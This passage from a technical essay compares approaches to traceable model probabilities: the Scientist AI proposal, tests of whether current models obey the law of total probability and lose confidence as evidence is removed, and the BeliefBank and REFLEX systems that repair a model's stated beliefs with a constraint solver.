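To see how the averaging works, suppose two fan sites both state that the Smiths met at an audition. With invented numbers, let the claim start at 0.1, and let a site make it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. One site raises the probability to 0.4, and two independent sites raise it to 0.8. If the second site copied the first, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at 0.4. The Explainer might therefore propose the hidden statement "the second site copied the first". If that starts at 0.5, the match between the sites raises it to 0.77, because copying makes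 a match more likely. The answer is then

0.77 × 0.4 + 0.23 × 0.8 = 0.49.

A probabilistic database could do the same calculation, but only if somebody had written a rule about these two sites. The Explainer is supposed to suggest copying as a possibility without being prompted, which would deal with errors that pages copy from one another without attribution.

### What a person could inspect

For the audition question, Scientist AI could show its answer with an explanation trace listing the hidden statements and their probabilities. A reader could check the sum above and see that the answer depends mainly on whether one site copied the other. Anyone with access to the training records could also look up who claimed what.

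The step from the records to the 0.77 happens inside the model's weights, so the trace doesn't show which of millions of records produced the number or how much each one mattered. With a store, a reader who doubts a number can follow it to a row and a page. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report everything its weights encode. The Explainer can express only what can be put into words. LawZero describes the system's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable", which is fair for the arithmetic but not for the numbers that go into it.

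A Predictor that has a probability for every sentence also has no empty rows. It might give heads a probability of 0.5 for both the tested and the untested coin from the earlier example. To tell the coins apart, a reader would have to think of asking a further question, such as how likely heads would be on the next toss if this one landed heads. The answer should rise noticeably above 0.5 only for the untested coin.

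The design includes a special output, "noprediction", mainly to withhold answers that could cause harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a probability of 55%, the software estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, and the user sees only "noprediction". Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining when the Predictor's error may be large. If the software used the same symbol in both cases, users couldn't tell whether an answer was withheld because it was dangerous or because the Predictor might be wrong.

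The Predictor can be wrong in two ways. The ideal posterior may be mistaken because the records are incomplete or the prior is bad, and the Predictor may fail to match that posterior because computing power is limited. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about the second error directly, with statements such as "the ideal probability lies between 0.3 and 0.5". Like the limits in the section on probabilistic databases, such a range would express unfinished computation rather than missing evidence.

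They also define a kind of overconfidence to avoid. With a tolerance of 0.1, it occurs when the Predictor assigns a statement a probability above 0.95 but the ideal posterior assigns it less than 0.9, or in the equivalent case near zero. They prove that such cases become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, and a sceptic would mainly doubt that assumption. The proof also allows large errors on rare questions, so answers about obscure people are again the least protected.

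Nobody can yet test these claims on a finished system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that labels the records must achieve, but give no complete method for achieving it. They also don't want to start from an existing language model, so the Predictor would need training from scratch. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the paper makes a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

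### Do current models obey the law of total probability?

One part of the proposal can be tested on existing models. Averaging over hidden statements relies on the law of total probability,

P(X) = ∑_z P(z) × P(X | z),

where z runs over the possible states of something hidden. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked whether seven current models follow it without any special training.

In one of the test items, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The prompt states how accurate careful and careless sources are and gives each source's track record, but doesn't say which kind each source is. These are the correct probabilities for one source, a gazette:

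| Question | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Is the gazette careful? | 0.258 |
| Is it careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if it is careless? | 0.374 |

The probability that the plant will close is therefore

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.029 + 0.278 = 0.307.

Potash asked the model each question in a separate call, including the direct question of whether the plant will close, so that no answer could influence another. The gap between the direct answer and the one calculated from the parts is the difference in their log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If a model got all four parts right but answered 0.35 to the direct question, the gap would be −0.62 − (−0.81), or about 0.2. Near a probability of one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

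Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. Other items involved machine faults, batteries, and claims that combine several facts about invented people and companies. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which helps distinguish a persistent gap, which remains under every wording, from noise, which changes at random with the wording and would shrink if several answers were averaged.

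| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (not clearly above zero) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (not clearly above zero) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

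All figures are in log-odds. The persistent gap gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average. This happens for DeepSeek, which was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

The top two models are very coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Three others have substantial persistent gaps that differ in size and direction from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. The figures for persistent gaps are rough because they come from only 83 cases.

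Models did best when the prompt supplied every number for a single calculation. They did worst when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the claim combined several facts. In those cases, Gemini's average gap was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. Reasoning length ranged from about 400 tokens per answer for GPT-6.1 Sol to about 16,900 for DeepSeek, but longer reasoning didn't help.

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was at most 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. That also makes a large gap a useful warning, because anyone can measure the gap without knowing the right answer.

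The gap between the direct answer and the answer built from parts doesn't show which one to trust. Where the gap was large, the answer built from parts was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku. Across all cases, it was closer than the direct answer less than half the time for every model. For current models, averaging over hidden causes is therefore more useful for checking an answer than for correcting it. A Predictor trained for the purpose might do better.

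### Coherent but wrong, calibrated but inconsistent

A model can pass Potash's test and still be badly calibrated. Suppose we ask two models about 100 film credits, 60 of which are real, and about the negation of each credit, such as "Pitt did not act in *Ali*".

Model A gives 0.9 to every credit and 0.1 to every negation. The two always add up to 1, so its answers are coherent, but only 60% of the credits are real.

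Model B assigns a probability of 0.6 to every credit. It assigns 0.2 to 50 of the negations and 0.6 to the other 50, of which 30 are true. Of the 150 statements it puts at 0.6, 90 are true, and of the 50 it puts at 0.2, 10 are true, so it is perfectly calibrated. Yet its probabilities for a credit and its negation add up to either 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1.

A coherence test detects only B, and it only requires asking the model more questions. A calibration test detects only A, and someone has to find out which credits are real, which takes as much work for a model as for a store.

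### Taking the evidence away

A good source of probabilities should also give less certain estimates when it has less information. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) takes this standard from multiple imputation, a statistical method that fills in missing data several times so that the spread of the results reflects how much is missing.

The test used 400 questions with short answers, each with a passage from SQuAD, a standard reading test. Van Buuren cut the passages down in steps until nothing was left, and asked GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have since replaced, each question ten times at every step. There were two measures of certainty. Confidence is the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread:

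H = −∑ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers that are the k-th version. If five answers agree and the other five also agree with each other, confidence is 0.5 and entropy is 0.69. If the other five all differ, confidence is still 0.5, but entropy rises to 1.50.

Entropy rose steadily as the passages shrank, but confidence fell much too slowly. On 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, removing it entirely reduced accuracy to 5%, while confidence was still 52%. This comparison somewhat favours entropy, because van Buuren used entropy to choose those questions, but entropy was also the better guide to accuracy across all 400 questions.

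Neither measure detects a mistake that the model makes every time. When asked what "AFC" stands for without the passage, the model kept answering "Asian Football Confederation", with a confidence of 1 and an entropy of 0, although the passage was about the American Football Conference. On about 10% of the questions, the model answered correctly with the passage but gave the same wrong answer every time without it.

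A store passes this test by construction, because deleting a row removes it from the lineage of every answer that used it. We don't know how newer models would do, or whether a Predictor's stated probabilities would behave better than estimates from repeated sampling.

### Writing the model's answers down

A compromise keeps the model as the source of knowledge but records its answers where people can read them. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores each answer as a sentence with a true or false label and a weight, such as "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. It also has weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A program called a constraint solver then searches for the labels with the lowest total penalty, where each changed answer or broken rule adds its weight to the penalty.

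Suppose the model answers yes to both "a swallow is a bird" (0.9) and "a swallow is a fish" (0.6), and a rule with weight 1 forbids anything from being both. The penalty is 1 for keeping both answers, 0.9 for changing the first, and 0.6 for changing the second, so the solver changes the second.

The researchers tested this on 85 animals and plants. On its own, the model answered yes far too readily, even to "a poodle is a bathroom". With the solver, the F1 score rose from 69.3 to 85.8, and to 86.6 when the system also placed related earlier answers before each new question. Consistency with the rules rose from about 73% to about 95%.

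Repairs can also introduce errors. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed that answer because rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules together outweighed a strong one. A reader who saw only the repaired entry wouldn't know that the model's original answer was right, so the network should keep both answers.

BeliefBank needed 2,612 rules. People selected and checked 1,836 of them by hand, and the other 776 came from existing taxonomies, on the assumption that sibling categories, such as birds and fish, exclude each other. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, in which the model also writes the rules. When asked which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider, the model answered yes to both and was more confident about the spider. REFLEX asked the model for its reasons, then for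 reasons behind those reasons, and asked it whether each one was true. The model's reasons were that giraffes are mammals and mammals give live birth, and that spiders are rodents. The solver found that rejecting the spider answer was the repair with the lowest penalty.

REFLEX made the answers 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent without lowering overall accuracy. A reader can see why the system chose the giraffe and spot an absurd premise such as the one about rodents. But every statement in the network comes from the same model, so a false premise that fits with the others will stay in. The network also has no source pages, and a missing statement means only that the process never generated it.

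### How the approaches compare

| | Uncertain knowledge store | Scientist AI, as proposed | BeliefBank and REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whatever the tables can express | Any statement that is true or false | Whatever the model can state, though BeliefBank needs rules for each topic |
| Traceability | From the answer to rows and source pages | From the answer to hidden causes, but not to the records behind them | From the answer to the model's other answers |
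| Correction | Edit the row | Add records and train again | Edit an entry and let the solver adjust the rest |
| Main cost | Building the store and keeping it up to date | Training a new model, and several calls per question | Collecting rules, largely by hand, in BeliefBank; over 350 statements per question in REFLEX |

Asking the model for its own probabilities clearly gives better coverage, since it produces a probability for every sentence. But that probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A 0.49 looks the same whether it comes from two fan sites or from nothing, whereas a reader can find out that a knowledge store has no table for first meetings.

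The store and the written network are easier to correct than the model's own probabilities. When people fixed an average of six bad entries early in a BeliefBank run, the final F1 score and consistency each rose by two points beyond the effect of the fixes themselves. With Scientist AI, new evidence enters the weights only in the next round of training.

Asking a model several questions instead of one adds a modest cost. Splitting a question over two hidden states takes five calls, which would cost between about 0.2 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 22 cents with Grok 4.7 at the prices Potash paid. Training a Predictor from scratch would cost vastly more, but so might curating a store that covers as much.

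A developer could combine the two approaches. Scientist AI's Predictor accepts conditions along with a question, and those conditions could be rows from a store. Suppose it gives the audition story a probability of 0.49 without any rows, and 0.9 with a row that cites an interview with the couple. The reader can then open the cited page and see how much the answer depends on it. The intervention test would show, without retraining, whether the answer follows the store. If the store couldn't express the question, the system could still give the 0.49, marked as the model's own estimate with no source.
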